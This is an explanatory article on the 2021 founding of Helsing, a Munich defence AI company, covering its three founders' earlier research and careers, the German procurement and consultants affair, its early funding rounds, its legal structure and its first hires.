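# The founding of Helsing in 2021

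## What Helsing is, and what Reil and Köhler did before it

Helsing is a defence company in Munich that develops artificial intelligence for the armed forces of democracies. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in 2021. The company began with software that interprets data from military sensors, and has since added strike drones, underwater drones and an uncrewed combat aircraft. After a funding round in July 2026, Dina (2026) called it Europe's largest defence startup in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*. Scherf had worked at the consultancy McKinsey and the German defence ministry. Reil had trained as a biologist and run a company that made animation software and games, and Köhler was a physicist who had used neural networks to sort medical images.

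### Investment rounds and deep learning

A young company whose sales cannot yet fund its growth can raise money by selling new shares to outside investors, usually in several rounds over some years. The first, the seed round, typically pays for a small team and an early product. The first large round after that is the Series A, followed by the Series B, Series C and so on. The law firm POELLATH, which advised one of Helsing's investors, put the company's Series C at €450 million. In each round, the company and the investors agree on a valuation, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If Helsing's $18 billion valuation in July 2026 includes the $1.8 billion of new money, the investors in that round bought about a tenth of the company. Existing shareholders who bought no more shares, including the founders, then owned a smaller fraction of it.

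A neural network is a program made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of neurons to find patterns in data such as images or sound; "deep" refers to the layers. Engineers train a network to recognise tumours or vehicles by showing it example images together with the right answers, so they don't have to write down what a tumour or a vehicle looks like. After each batch of examples, a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

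Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no list of right answers, such as steering an aircraft. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to good scores more likely.

### Reil's evolved walkers

Reil took a bachelor's degree in biological sciences at Oxford in 1998 and a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems at the University of Sussex in 1999. He then returned to Oxford's zoology department for a doctorate in theoretical biology, while also teaching courses on artificial life and neural networks. One of his subjects was the central pattern generator, a circuit of nerve cells that produces the rhythm behind movements such as walking. With Phil Husbands, who headed the evolutionary systems group at Sussex, he set out to evolve such a circuit on a computer and use it to control walking on two legs.

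Reil and Husbands began *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking in a Real-Time Physics Environment* (2002) with the shortcomings of the methods animators then used. Motion capture films a real person and transfers the movement to a computer figure. The result looks realistic, but animators cannot easily adapt it to new movements or non-human bodies. The alternative was a hand-built program that moved the figure through stages such as heel contact and toe contact. Someone had to tune every stage for every gait, and the walk looked too regular to be convincing.

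The body in their simulation was little more than two legs joined by a link. Each hip could swing forwards and sideways and each knee could bend, which made six movements to control. The feet were spheres with a radius of eight centimetres, because ankles would have made the search considerably larger. Commercial physics software calculated how the legs moved under gravity and against the floor. It ran much faster than real time, so a computer could run thousands of attempts.

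A network of ten neurons drove the joints. Every neuron was connected to the others in both directions, so activity could circulate. Six neurons each set a target angle for one of the six movements, and a simulated damped spring pulled the limb towards that angle. Just over a hundred numbers determined a network's behaviour. Most were connection weights, and the rest were each neuron's time constant, which sets how quickly it reacts, and bias, which sets how readily it switches on. The network received no information about leg position or balance. It could only generate a rhythm, so walking depended on finding one that kept the body upright.

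Each attempt began with the figure standing upright and lasted at most 50 simulated seconds. The score was the straight-line distance between where the figure started and where it ended up, so walking in circles earned very little. An attempt ended early if the figure's centre of gravity dropped below a set height, which penalised falls and ruled out some of the more grotesque ways of moving.

An evolutionary run started with 50 networks whose numbers were random. Once all 50 had made their attempt, the program replaced the lower-scoring half with copies of the upper half. It also made small random changes to the numbers, on average one per network. Changes that carried the figure a little further tended to survive and be copied, while harmful ones tended to disappear. Reil and Husbands ran this for 120 generations, or some 6,000 attempts, and repeated the procedure 100 times from new random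 starts.

Ten of the 100 runs produced a figure that was still walking when time ran out. The best walkers from those runs averaged 20.6 metres, against 7.9 metres for the best from the other 90, and kept walking indefinitely in longer trials. Some swung their knees, others walked stiff-legged, and a few runs produced figures that walked backwards.

Most of the failures occurred because the network never produced a lasting rhythm, so the figure moved forward only while the network's activity was settling down. When Reil and Husbands added a reward for cyclic activity to the score, the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 80%, which illustrates how heavily this kind of method depends on what the designer chooses to reward. Computer time fell by much less, because the program had already been cutting bad attempts short.

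The conditions were easy, as the walkers always started from the same stance on a flat floor. In a further experiment, Reil and Husbands gave the best walker two simulated ears and evolved only the ten connections that fed the sound signal into the network. The figure turned and walked towards the sound, but its gait became unstable as it got close. They concluded that a robust walker would need a sense of balance and of where its limbs were. They also warned that a controller evolved in simulation might fail on a physical robot because the simulated physics was too inaccurate, a problem known as the "reality gap". As far as they knew, nobody had previously used evolution to make a physically simulated figure walk in three dimensions.

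### NaturalMotion, 2001 to 2014

Reil founded NaturalMotion in November 2001 with Michael Buckland and Tariq Iqbal, as a spin-out from Oxford. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, he dropped out of his doctorate to do it. The biography printed with the 2002 paper describes him as still working towards the degree, but he and Husbands submitted their last revision in July 2001, four months before he founded the company.

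The paper contains a fair part of the commercial case for such a company. The method was automatic, so an animator who changed the body could evolve a new controller for it. The finished controllers typically needed only about 0.5% of the processing power that the graphics and physics took up. This made them attractive for games, which have to calculate everything during play.

NaturalMotion's first main product was Endorphin, a program for film and game animators that the company described as a tool for creating virtual stuntmen. The animator placed a figure in a scene, and the software calculated how a body with muscles and reflexes would stumble or fall. Endorphin combined simulated physics with genetic algorithms, the family of methods used to evolve the walkers, so the research and the product are technically connected. No published source shows whether any of the ten-neuron walkers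 themselves ended up in it. A second product, Euphoria, did similar calculations during a game, so that a character reacted differently each time something hit it. Rockstar Games licensed Euphoria and used it in *Grand Theft Auto IV*. The company's third tool, Morpheme, was more conventional and blended existing animations.

After some years of selling tools to other studios, NaturalMotion began making its own games. *Backbreaker Football* came out for the iPhone in 2009 and reached five million downloads. The company set up a games division in November 2010 and moved into free-to-play titles, which cost nothing to download and earn money from in-game purchases. *My Horse* followed in 2011. *CSR Racing* took more than $12 million in its first month in 2012, and NaturalMotion bought its developer, BossAlien, that August. In September, Reil presented *Clumsy Ninja*, the first mobile game to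 use Euphoria, at Apple's announcement of the iPhone 5. The game came out more than a year later.

Zynga, the American games company, bought NaturalMotion in January 2014 for a reported $527 million. By then Reil was a games executive, and NaturalMotion's great commercial success was a game about cars. Any account that links the Oxford research to Helsing has to include his years in the games industry.

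### Köhler's research and Hellsicht

Less public information is available about Köhler. POELLATH, which misspells his surname, describes him as a physicist. Contrary Research says he worked on AI for healthcare at Helmholtz Zentrum München, a public research centre for environmental health. A Niklas Köhler is listed second among eight authors on a *Nature Communications* article from the centre's Institute of Computational Biology. This is very probably the same man, since the name and the centre match and the article's affiliations include the physics department of LMU Munich, but the article has no author biographies to confirm it.

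In *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning* (2017), Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues tried to tell from photographs which stage of its cycle a cell had reached. Biologists can find this out with fluorescent stains, but stains may disturb the cell. The team had images of 32,266 Jurkat cells, a laboratory line of human immune cells, from an instrument that photographs large numbers of cells one at a time. They used stains to label the cells' stages for training, but gave the neural network only the two image channels that do not rely on fluorescence. They noted that a little of the fluorescent signal might have leaked into those channels.

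The network had 42 layers and took in the raw images, resized to a common format. An earlier paper, *Label-free cell cycle analysis for high-throughput imaging flow cytometry*, from 2016, first measured features of each cell with image-analysis software and then trained a more traditional learning program on the measurements. The older method was right 92.35% of the time when sorting cells into five classes, four stages of division and one class for everything in between. The deep network was right 98.73% of the time, which cut the error rate to about a sixth.

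These percentages make the network look somewhat better than it was. Cells spend most of their time between divisions, and 97.78% of the cells in the set were at that point. A program that gave this answer for every image would have scored 97.78%, well above the older method and only a point below the new one. The types of error are more informative. The older method recognised dividing cells well but also labelled many ordinary cells as dividing, a mistake the deep network largely avoided. When the team split the large class into its three stages, making seven classes in all, accuracy fell to 79.40%. The imbalance between classes later made the same images useful for research on imbalanced data, such as *Data augmentation with improved regularisation and sampling for imbalanced blood cell image classification*.

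Two other results bear more on what Köhler did next. The team found that the trained network had arranged the cells internally in the correct order of the cell cycle, although the training labels gave only the names of the stages and not their sequence. A small separate cluster consisted of damaged and dead cells, which had no label in the training data. The method also worked on 30,000 photographs of human retinas, where the network ordered the stages of diabetic eye disease by severity. It processed about 1,000 cells a second on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly ten for traditional techniques.

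Around the same time, Köhler started Hellsicht, whose name is German for clairvoyance. The *HELLSICHT GmbH* entry in Munich Startup's directory of the city's young companies describes a service provider that advised clients on custom deep learning and built systems for them, including ones that check factory products for faults. It also analysed medical data. The entry gives 2016 as the founding year. BeBeez, reposting a December 2024 article from the news site Sifted, gives 2017 and adds that Hellsicht has since become part of Helsing. The directory last updated its entry in February 2017, so it is the source closer to the founding, but a small firm may well start work one year and complete its registration the next.

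The financial data site Zonebourse instead describes Hellsicht as a developer of AI for defence and security. The description is undated, so it may reflect a change of business before Helsing existed, or only what the firm became afterwards. In early 2017, however, Hellsicht was advertising to industry and research.

### What carried over to defence

Köhler has said, in a remark quoted by Contrary Research, that the methods for detecting drones are "not so dissimilar" from those for spotting a tumour in a CT scan. As a claim about technique, this is easy to accept, because both jobs involve picking out something small and rare from a large amount of data in which nearly everything is harmless. The World Economic Forum's *Helsing* profile describes the company's ambition in similar terms, as "turning unstructured sensor data into information advantage for democratic governments".

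Some details of the 2017 paper, such as the method's speed on modest hardware or the cluster of cells that nobody had labelled, could be read as anticipating Helsing's needs, but this is inference and the comparison has limits. Unlike cells, opponents in war camouflage themselves and change their appearance when someone learns to recognise them. The Helmholtz team also had tens of thousands of reliably labelled images, which are rare in most military settings.

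The resemblance is more striking in Reil's case, but the testimony is weaker. Helsing has a program called Centaur that trains an AI pilot by reinforcement learning. The investment firm Earlybird says training starts on cheap, simple simulators, moves to more faithful ones, and ends with a network small enough to run on tiny chips. Helsing reported in September 2026 that Centaur had beaten human pilots several times in simulated air combat, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). Like the walking paper, Centaur involves a simulated body, a compact network, a score and a very large number of attempts, and its graded simulators look like an answer to the reality gap. The learning method is different, since evolution copies and mutates whole networks, while reinforcement learning adjusts one network according to its rewards.

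In the remarks that Contrary Research quotes, Reil discusses the computing power that Centaur needs but does not mention his walkers or NaturalMotion. The Sifted article that BeBeez reposted suggests that his time in the games industry "seems to have played a part" in Helsing's products, but this is the journalist's interpretation, and the article offers no evidence for it.

There are also reasons to doubt that Helsing's expertise came directly from Reil. Helsing bought Design AI, which specialised in reinforcement learning, in 2022, and since 2023 its head of AI has been Antoine Bordes, who had spent nine years at Meta's research laboratory. Shield AI, an American competitor, has built its own AI pilot. By 2021, simulation and learned control were widely known among AI engineers. Reil had worked with both since his twenties, so it is reasonable to think he understood their promise earlier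 than most founders of defence companies. It is more certain that he brought commercial experience, because he had already turned university research into a company and run it for 13 years.

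## Gundbert Scherf at McKinsey and the defence ministry

Of the three founders, only Gundbert Scherf had clearly spent his earlier career in defence. He studied at Cambridge as a Marie Curie fellow, at the Free University of Berlin and at Sciences Po in Paris, according to *Gundbert Scherf*, a short biography by the Estonian think tank ICDS. One of his colleagues at McKinsey was Katrin Suder. She had run the firm's Berlin office since 2007 and coordinated its work for public authorities since 2009, according to *McKinsey's Client Projects*, a critical article from early 2020 on the website German Foreign Policy.

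Ursula von der Leyen became defence minister in 2013 with the task of modernising a badly organised procurement system that many of her predecessors had failed to fix. Brandt wrote in *Unter guten Freunden* (2020) that she said she ran the ministry like the head of a company, and that she opened it to outside consultants. On 1 August 2014 she made Suder a state secretary, the rank directly below the minister. In September Suder brought in Scherf as commissioner for the strategic steering of armaments. He held the post until December 2016, then returned to McKinsey, this time as a partner. These dates come from *Kurzbericht über meine persönlichen Erkenntnisse aus dem Untersuchungsausschuss zur Berateraffäre*, a personal report written in March 2020 by Katja Keul, a member of parliament for the opposition Greens.

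### German procurement in 2014

Von der Leyen had ordered an outside review of the largest arms projects before Suder arrived. In June 2014 the Bundeswehr's procurement office in Koblenz hired the auditing firm KPMG and the engineering consultancy P3, with the law firm TaylorWessing as a subcontractor. They had three months to examine nine projects worth more than €50 billion in total, including a fighter, a transport aircraft, two helicopters and a frigate. The public version of their findings, *Umfassende Bestandsaufnahme und Risikoanalyse zentraler Rüstungsprojekte* (2014), is an extract from a longer restricted report.

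The reviewers examined the Puma most closely. It is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. The Bundeswehr began the project in 2002 to replace a model it had used since 1971. It planned for the first production vehicle in 2008 and the whole fleet by 2014. By September 2014 it had received 13 vehicles, all for testing. The army hoped to start using the Puma that November, six years late by the reviewers' count and without its anti-tank missile. The planned order had shrunk from 1,152 vehicles to 350.

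Part of the trouble came from the requirement that the Puma fit inside the A400M transport aircraft, another of the nine projects, which capped its weight at 31.45 tonnes. Largely because of this limit, the designers replaced the intended cannon with a smaller one. The missile meant to make up the difference would not be ready before 2018. Crews would still have to remove the side armour before a flight, so moving four Pumas would take six aircraft. Flying two companies, or 28 vehicles, at once would have tied up Germany's entire future A400M fleet.

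The timetable was also unrealistic. Planners allowed 30 months for the project phase and assumed that 60% of the components would already be on the market. In 2007 the Bundeswehr ordered full production, although the design of the five vehicles delivered by then was still unfinished. It moved the remaining development and testing into the first production batches. The reviewers concluded that the delay arose mainly because the buyer wanted to keep both time and cost low while demanding as much innovation as possible. They found no record of why the phases had become shorter and overlapped, and they did not rule out instructions from outside the project.

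The review's terms covered only the public buyer, and the consultants neither questioned nor assessed the arms companies. The review is good evidence that the state managed its projects badly, but it cannot show how much of the delay was the manufacturers' fault. The consultants accordingly proposed managerial remedies: better control of projects and risks from the first analysis through to service, and reports that gave each level of the hierarchy, and parliament, a truthful picture.

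### The commissioner's post

Scherf's post already appears in the review's list of abbreviations, as "BeaRü", so the ministry cannot have created it in response to the consultants' final report. The post was still closely connected to the review. The ministry's brochure of December 2015, *Das Bundesministerium der Verteidigung stellt sich vor*, lists the commissioner's tasks as providing strategic ideas for the Bundeswehr's armaments work, steering the continuing improvement of the procurement system, and overseeing risk management in the central arms projects. The last two correspond closely to what the consultants had recommended in the review.

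The brochure's organisation chart places Scherf directly under Suder, outside the ministry's nine departments, and shows no department under him. Suder was also responsible for the equipment department, which managed arms projects, and for the planning department's work on what the forces would need. Scherf had an overview of all the major projects, but his influence must have depended largely on Suder's backing. Wikipedia's article *Katrin Suder* says he stood in for her while she was away after the birth of a child. If that is right, he temporarily did the work of one of the ministry's two permanent state secretaries.

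As part of the reform, the ministry (BMVg) also held talks with the trade association of German arms makers (BDSV). They published the first results in *1. Ergebnisbericht Dialog zu Themen der Agenda Rüstung* (2015). Suder argued in her foreword that large projects succeed only if customer and contractor work together professionally and can rely on each other.

There is no official support for the claim, found in some accounts of Scherf's career, that he helped to create the Bundeswehr's cyber and information service, the branch that runs its networks and conducts operations in cyberspace. The official brochure lists only armaments duties for his post and places information technology in the equipment department, under a separate IT director. The ministry later created a department for cyber and information technology, headed by another of Suder's recruits, a specialist whom Keul names as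 Mühleck. The service began work in April 2017, after Scherf had left. His later biographies, from ICDS and in Warsaw Security Forum's *Gundbert Scherf*, do not mention a role in it either. He may have advised on the plans in 2016, after the brochure came out, since Suder was in charge of them, but the claim is best left out of his record.

### The consultants affair

Von der Leyen's reforms relied heavily on outside advisers, and the ministry lost track of them. Germany's federal audit office reported that the ministry had broken the rules in awarding contracts to consultants, and questioned whether it needed some of them. In November 2018 von der Leyen admitted mistakes in the award of contracts worth hundreds of millions of euros, as DW reported in *Bundestag to probe defense minister over contracts*. The government told members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the Koblenz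 office could compile a full list of its consultancy contracts only by going through every file by hand.

The defence committee is the only Bundestag committee that can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and it must do so if a quarter of its members ask. The Greens, the Left and the liberal FDP, all in opposition, used this right in January 2019. According to the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2021), the inquiry heard 41 witnesses and one expert, and drew on more than 4,700 files. It held its last hearing in February 2020 and completed its report that September.

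Much of the evidence concerned Accenture, a consultancy that won work on maintenance software without a separate tender, as a subcontractor under another firm's existing agreement. The Accenture consultant Timo Noetzel was a friend of Suder's and had worked with her at McKinsey. *McKinsey's Client Projects*, citing a blog on public procurement, names Scherf as one of the godfathers at the baptism of Noetzel's five children in September 2016. The article does not allege that Scherf was involved in the Accenture contract, and Keul's account of that contract does not mention him.

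Keul made a different allegation against Scherf. She wrote that while he was commissioner he repeatedly awarded contracts "freihändig", meaning directly and without a tender, to LEAD, the firm of a man named Triebel, who moderated public events. Triebel also knew Suder from her McKinsey years. In that passage Keul did not say whether the law had required a tender, and she did not give the number, dates or value of the contracts.

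Keul went further in her conclusions, grouping Scherf with General Erhard Bühler, the head of planning, and the managing director of the Bundeswehr's IT company. She argued that all three should not have helped choose the contractors, because they knew them and Suder too well. She wrote that they had done so anyway and had also pressed the contracting offices to avoid legally required tenders. In other parts of the affair, her report describes officials dictating a subcontractor to the Koblenz office or stopping a selection procedure when their preferred law firm lost, but it describes no comparable episode for Scherf. Her account of the damage to public funds also omits the moderation contracts. The charge of repeated direct awards is therefore specific enough to take seriously, but the charge that Scherf applied pressure is a generalisation from other cases.

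Keul was also a party to the dispute, since her parliamentary group had helped to force the inquiry, and she published her findings six months before the committee agreed its report. The committee's majority, made up of the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, found that von der Leyen had signed hardly any of the decisions herself and that state secretaries had often taken them. The Christian Democrats' defence spokesman, Henning Otte, called the inquiry "much ado about nothing". The three opposition groups wrote a dissenting opinion that held the minister responsible overall and described a "system of organised irresponsibility". Brandt, who summarised both views for the weekly *Jungle World*, reported no finding by either side on Scherf. But the majority's finding about the state secretaries drew attention to the level at which Suder and her staff worked.

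In her defence, Suder told the committee that everyone in the ministry knew about her McKinsey background and her friendship with Noetzel. She said she had met every compliance requirement because she had kept out of the award of contracts, which was Koblenz's responsibility. Suder, Noetzel and Bühler all testified that they had kept their private and professional lives separate. None of this addresses the point about LEAD, and neither Keul nor Brandt records a reply from Scherf. Keul established that the ministry had no rule requiring officials to report personal ties to contractors.

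### Expertise or revolving door

A start-up that wants to sell to an army has to know which department defines a need, which one manages the project, who signs the contract and how long each step takes. Scherf had spent more than two years in a post where he could watch this process, and its failures, across the Bundeswehr's largest projects. He had also advised companies on the selling side. The Puma review describes almost exactly the problem a young supplier can face, in which a customer asks for untested technology, sets an early deadline and then keeps changing the design. A games entrepreneur and a physicist would have had good reason to want a partner with this experience. It is harder to say how good Scherf was at the job. Neither the brochure nor the critics of the consultants credit him with a particular reform, and two years were too short to turn round projects that had been running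 for a decade or more.

Critics describe the same career as an example of the revolving door, in which people move between a public body and the firms that profit from its decisions. Marischka, writing for the anti-militarist research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, treats the arrival of Suder and her "McKinsey confidant" Scherf as part of a cultural revolution in the ministry, during which consultancies won lucrative contracts and seemed to cooperate more than compete. *McKinsey's Client Projects* puts the firm's direct contracts from the ministry at around €7.5 million between 2014 and 2018, with about as much again through subcontracts from the defence company IABG. It does not claim that Scherf awarded any of this money, and he had left the ministry before the period ended. His return to McKinsey within weeks of leaving is stronger evidence for the critics' view. His work there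 came to include projects for aerospace and security companies, and the firm advertised its "Bundeswehr experience".

These readings are compatible, because what made Scherf useful to a supplier also worries the critics. Anyone may sell their knowledge of how a ministry buys, but personal access to decision-makers or knowledge of a competitor's confidential terms would be an unfair advantage. Keul's and Brandt's remarks and the German Foreign Policy article all predate Helsing, so they cannot show which of these he brought to the company.

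Keul proposed a compulsory waiting period for the ministry's leadership, similar to the one for Bundeswehr officers, to prevent direct moves between the ministry and its contractors. She also called for officials to declare personal acquaintances in the industry and for a contracting office that did not take instructions from the ministry. The case for a waiting period is strong when someone goes straight from overseeing arms projects to advising arms companies. But people with industry knowledge are less likely to accept a two-year post if they cannot work in their field afterwards, and Keul accepted that von der Leyen and Suder had hired such outsiders so that the ministry could deal with the industry as an equal.

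Keul did not propose a length for the ban. A ban of one or two years would have stopped Scherf's move to McKinsey at the start of 2017, or at least kept him away from defence clients there. It would have expired well before he founded Helsing with Reil and Köhler in 2021, more than four years after leaving the ministry.

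## The founding year: company, money and first hires

Reil, Scherf and Köhler first met in 2020, according to Scherf's remarks in *Combat AI from Europe*, Ukrinform's report from a press day at Helsing's headquarters. They founded the company in 2021, and by the end of March 2022 it had agreed two rounds of investment, opened offices in three cities and appointed a former head of Airbus to its board.

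### Date, seat and legal form

The founders of a German limited company, or GmbH, sign its articles of association before a notary, but the company fully exists in law only once a local court has entered it in the commercial register. Helsing's articles date from 27 January 2021, according to the register notices copied in Implisense's *Helsing GmbH*. The company's first annual accounts, in PwC's *Erstellung des Jahresabschlusses*, start the financial year on the same day but give 17 March, presumably the day of registration, as the founding date.

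Both "early 2021" and "March 2021" are therefore defensible. Scherf seems to count from March, since he told Ukrinform the company was less than a year old when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Nordic 9's *Helsing to raise €102.5 million in a round backed by Prima Materia* wrongly gives the founding year as 2020, which is the year the founders met.

Helsing's seat was in Munich, where the court registered it under the number HRB 264368. Its first address was Sendlinger Straße 2, in the city centre. Nordic 9 and Silicon Canals called it Berlin-based in their reports on the Series A. The mistake is understandable, because Helsing also rented offices in Berlin, and Scherf and Reil reportedly lived there. Only Köhler lived in Munich. Helsing remained a GmbH until 2 June 2025, when it became a Societas Europaea, a type of company under European Union law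 (Helsing, 2025).

### How Hellsicht became part of Helsing

No public document describes how Helsing took over Hellsicht, Köhler's deep learning firm, but Hellsicht was very likely renamed Helsing Germany GmbH, a Helsing subsidiary. The trademark directory Trademarkdir lists Hellsicht at Sendlinger Straße 2, an address it shared with Helsing, and Köhler alone signed the subsidiary's accounts. Helsing's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2022 bis zum 31.12.2022* (2024) gives the subsidiary's register number as HRB 229885. The Munich court numbers companies in ascending order, so the subsidiary is considerably older than its parent.

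The parent company's balance sheet shows that shareholders had put €13.8 million into Helsing by the end of 2021, about €5.3 million more than the €8.5 million raised in the seed round. Helsing also held shares in affiliated companies worth €5.3 million, almost exactly the difference. The simplest explanation is that Hellsicht's owners exchanged their shares for Helsing shares, so the takeover cost little or no cash. However, the accounts do not break down the €5.3 million, and part of it may be shares in other subsidiaries.

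If the company Helsing bought was Hellsicht, it brought an office and a deep learning team with several years' experience of building systems for customers, so Helsing could start on software at once instead of spending its first months recruiting. Helsing would not have paid that price for Hellsicht's property. At the end of 2021, Helsing Germany GmbH had fixed assets of only €126,000, and its debts exceeded its assets by €1.2 million.

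### From €8.5 million to €102.5 million

Helsing raised its seed round in spring 2021, at most a few months after the founders signed the articles. Munich Startup names Robert Gentz and Rubin Ritter among the investors. Gentz co-founded the online retailer Zalando, and Ritter joined after its founding and later ran it jointly with him, though Munich Startup calls both men founders. Neither is named among the 27 shareholders listed in Helsing's first accounts, so they presumably invested through one of the holding companies on the list. The list includes no arms manufacturers, but it does include Ian Hogarth, Matthew Clifford and Nicolas Brusson, names that belong to well-known technology entrepreneurs in Britain and France.

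On 12 November, YPOG (2021), the law firm that advised Helsing, announced a Series A round of €102.5 million. Prima Materia, the investment company that Spotify's chief executive Daniel Ek had co-founded, supplied €100 million, and existing shareholders put in the rest. The round was about twelve times the size of the seed round and came little more than half a year later.

In 2021 Helsing's parent company had revenue of only €415,000 and lost €4.1 million. At that rate, €102.5 million would have lasted more than twenty years, so the money was clearly meant for a much larger company. By the end of the year the founders had already signed leases in Munich and Berlin, running to 2026, that committed Helsing to €10 million in rent, more than the entire seed round.

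Munich Startup put the valuation at over €400 million, nearly a thousand times the year's revenue. This can be roughly checked against the register, which shows that the shareholders voted on 21 October 2021 to increase the share capital by €7,500 to €42,437. If these new shares were the whole of the Series A, the investors received 17.7% of the company, which would imply a valuation of about €580 million including the investment, or €477 million without it. At a valuation of exactly €400 million including the investment, which is one way to read Nordic 9's figure, they would have received about a quarter of the company.

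A convertible bond of €50 million, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, makes this calculation less certain. Helsing had issued the bond by the end of 2021 but had not yet received any money for it, so the balance sheet shows both the debt and an equal claim on the lender. The accounts do not name the lender. The bond's size and timing suggest that it made up half of Prima Materia's investment. If so, the final stake would have depended on the terms of conversion.

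Helsing had only €1.9 million in the bank at that point, seven weeks after it had announced one of the largest investments in a European defence start-up. The deal still needed official approval on 27 January 2022, according to Prima Materia's law firm (Raue, 2022). Neither firm named the authority in its announcement. Germany's economics ministry can review a foreign investor's purchase of 10% or more of an arms company, even if the investor is from another EU country, as the Swedish firm Prima Materia is. Ek and the founders agreed the deal before the invasion of Ukraine, but much of the money may have arrived shortly before it or afterwards.

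Ek also received a seat on the board, which YPOG calls an advisory board. In a GmbH, the articles of association set such a board's powers, and the managing directors run the company. By 2025 Ek was Helsing's chairman.

### Why the sum was unusual

European defence start-ups had few customers in 2021, and those customers had limited budgets. Only four EU member states met NATO's target of spending 2% of national income on defence that year, compared with 16 in 2024, according to Contrary Research. Selling to governments was also slow. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an early investor in Helsing, said in an interview quoted by BeBeez that a supplier in Germany first has to convince the military and then get through the stages of parliamentary approval. Venture funds usually have to return money to their backers within about ten years, which makes such slow customers unattractive. Many funds had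 also promised their backers not to invest in weapons.

Ek was free of most of these constraints. A year earlier he had announced that he would put €1 billion of his own wealth mainly into European companies working on difficult technology. The investment in Helsing took a tenth of that sum, and Tech.eu's *Helsing raises €600M, more than doubling valuation to €12BN* (2025) describes it as Prima Materia's first significant investment. Almost all of the Series A came from Ek's investment company, so it is weak evidence that European investors in general had changed their minds about defence before the war.

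Other investors came later. Accel, a large venture capital firm, made its first defence investment in 42 years when it joined Helsing's 2024 round, according to BeBeez. Venture investment in Europe's defence, security and resilience sector reached a record $5.2 billion that year, according to a NATO Innovation Fund figure cited in Intradefairs' *Helsing, a European defence tech startup, secures €600 million in Series D*. NATO Innovation Fund (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $8.7 billion. Helsing's 2021 round of about $119 million looks small beside these totals, but its founders raised it before the market had taken off.

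### Three managing directors and three countries

All three founders were managing directors of the GmbH. Nordic 9 called Reil the chief executive in 2021. By late 2024 Reil and Scherf shared that job, while Köhler was president and chief product officer. It is not clear when they settled on this arrangement, but it follows from what each had done before. Reil was the company's best-known public face. Köhler looked after the product. Scherf dealt with governments, and zu Fürstenberg argued that getting contracts through the German system "requires somebody like Gundbert".

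None of the three founders had a clearly larger stake than the others. In January 2025 the holding companies of Scherf, Köhler and Reil owned 14.68%, 14.55% and 14.37% of Helsing, and Reil had some further shares in his own name. Together the three men still owned more than two and a half times as much as Prima Materia, the largest single shareholder.

Helsing first opened offices in Munich, Berlin and London. It planned to add a French subsidiary in the first quarter of 2022 to complete what it called its three home markets. Under this "multi-domestic approach", as the company called it, Helsing would operate as a local company in each country and give each state technology that only that state controlled. Armed forces are reluctant to share their sensor data with a foreign supplier, and a British company with British managers and security-cleared British staff has a better chance of getting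 access to it than a sales office run from Munich.

Helsing did not publicly explain why it chose these three countries, but it probably did so because they had the largest defence budgets in Europe, its early investors came from all three, and its founders had contacts in two. Scherf knew the ministry in Berlin, and Reil had spent his whole business career in Britain. Helsing lacked such connections in France, so it hired Marc Fontaine, who had worked at Airbus for more than 20 years and had been chief of staff to its chief executive. He became head of the French company in 2022.

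### The first hires

Sources disagree on how many people worked for Helsing at the end of 2021. YPOG, Helsing's law firm, wrote of a "team of over 70 experts as of today", and Silicon Canals also described an existing team of more than 70 researchers, engineers and specialists. Munich Startup reported that the company planned to expand to over 70, but this looks like a misreading of the announcement, since YPOG gave the figure as current.

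The accounts, however, give an average of 14 employees for the year. German companies usually calculate this average from the headcount at the end of each quarter. Four counts averaging 14 add up to about 56, so the parent company could not have employed 70 people at the end of December, even if nearly everyone had joined in the last three months. The figure of 70 is the company's own count. It is plausible for the group as a whole, and probably includes staff at Helsing Germany GmbH and the British company, and perhaps advisers and freelancers.

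Robert Fink joined in 2021 as chief technology officer. He had spent more than seven years at Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis software for governments, armed forces and businesses, rising to chief architect. He had worked on Foundry, its platform for combining an organisation's scattered data. Helsing's first product was to combine data from many military sensors, so Fink had already worked on a closely related problem on a large scale. Foundry was also a single platform that many customers could use, whereas Hellsicht had built custom systems for individual clients.

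Helsing's two senior British appointees knew the customer. Nick Elliott, a former senior official at the UK Ministry of Defence, became chief executive of Helsing UK. He brought an insider's understanding of how the ministry works, much as Scherf did in Berlin. General Sir Chris Deverell became a senior adviser. He had served in the British Army for 40 years, finally as commander of the UK's joint forces, where he oversaw areas including intelligence, cyber operations and information systems, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Chris Deverell*. These parts of the armed forces are the most likely to want software that interprets sensor data. Deverell also advises several other companies, including the defence contractor Babcock, so his role at Helsing was probably limited.

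Deverell's appointment is also relevant to the waiting periods that Keul had proposed for the German ministry. In Britain, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) vetted the jobs that senior officials and officers took after leaving Crown service, normally for the first two years. ACOBA's *Deverell, Chris* records that he left in September 2019. Helsing described his appointment as recent in November 2021, which would put it around or shortly after the end of the two years.

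Tom Enders joined the board on 29 March 2022, almost five weeks after the invasion. He had run Airbus and its predecessor EADS from 2005 to 2019, after five years building up the group's defence business. Earlier, he had worked on the planning staff of the German defence ministry. In the announcement by Helsing (2022), Scherf praised his "strategic mind and geopolitical acumen". Enders knew how to run an arms business across several countries whose governments all wanted a say in it, which was useful because Helsing wanted to build one. Helsing had been in the commercial register for barely a year and had little revenue, and Enders gave it credibility with defence ministers who would have known him but not its founders.

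## The stated mission of defending democracies, and how it has held up

Helsing's founders said in 2021 that they started the company because democracies were under threat and their armed forces collected more sensor data than they could use. They argued that software could turn this data into faster decisions, and that Europe should own that software.

### The argument of 2021

Reil traces his sense of threat to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. In remarks quoted by Contrary Research, he recalls a "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general" and a growing concern that open societies were falling behind in key technologies. In 2018, a protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract also made him wonder who would do such work if the best engineers refused.

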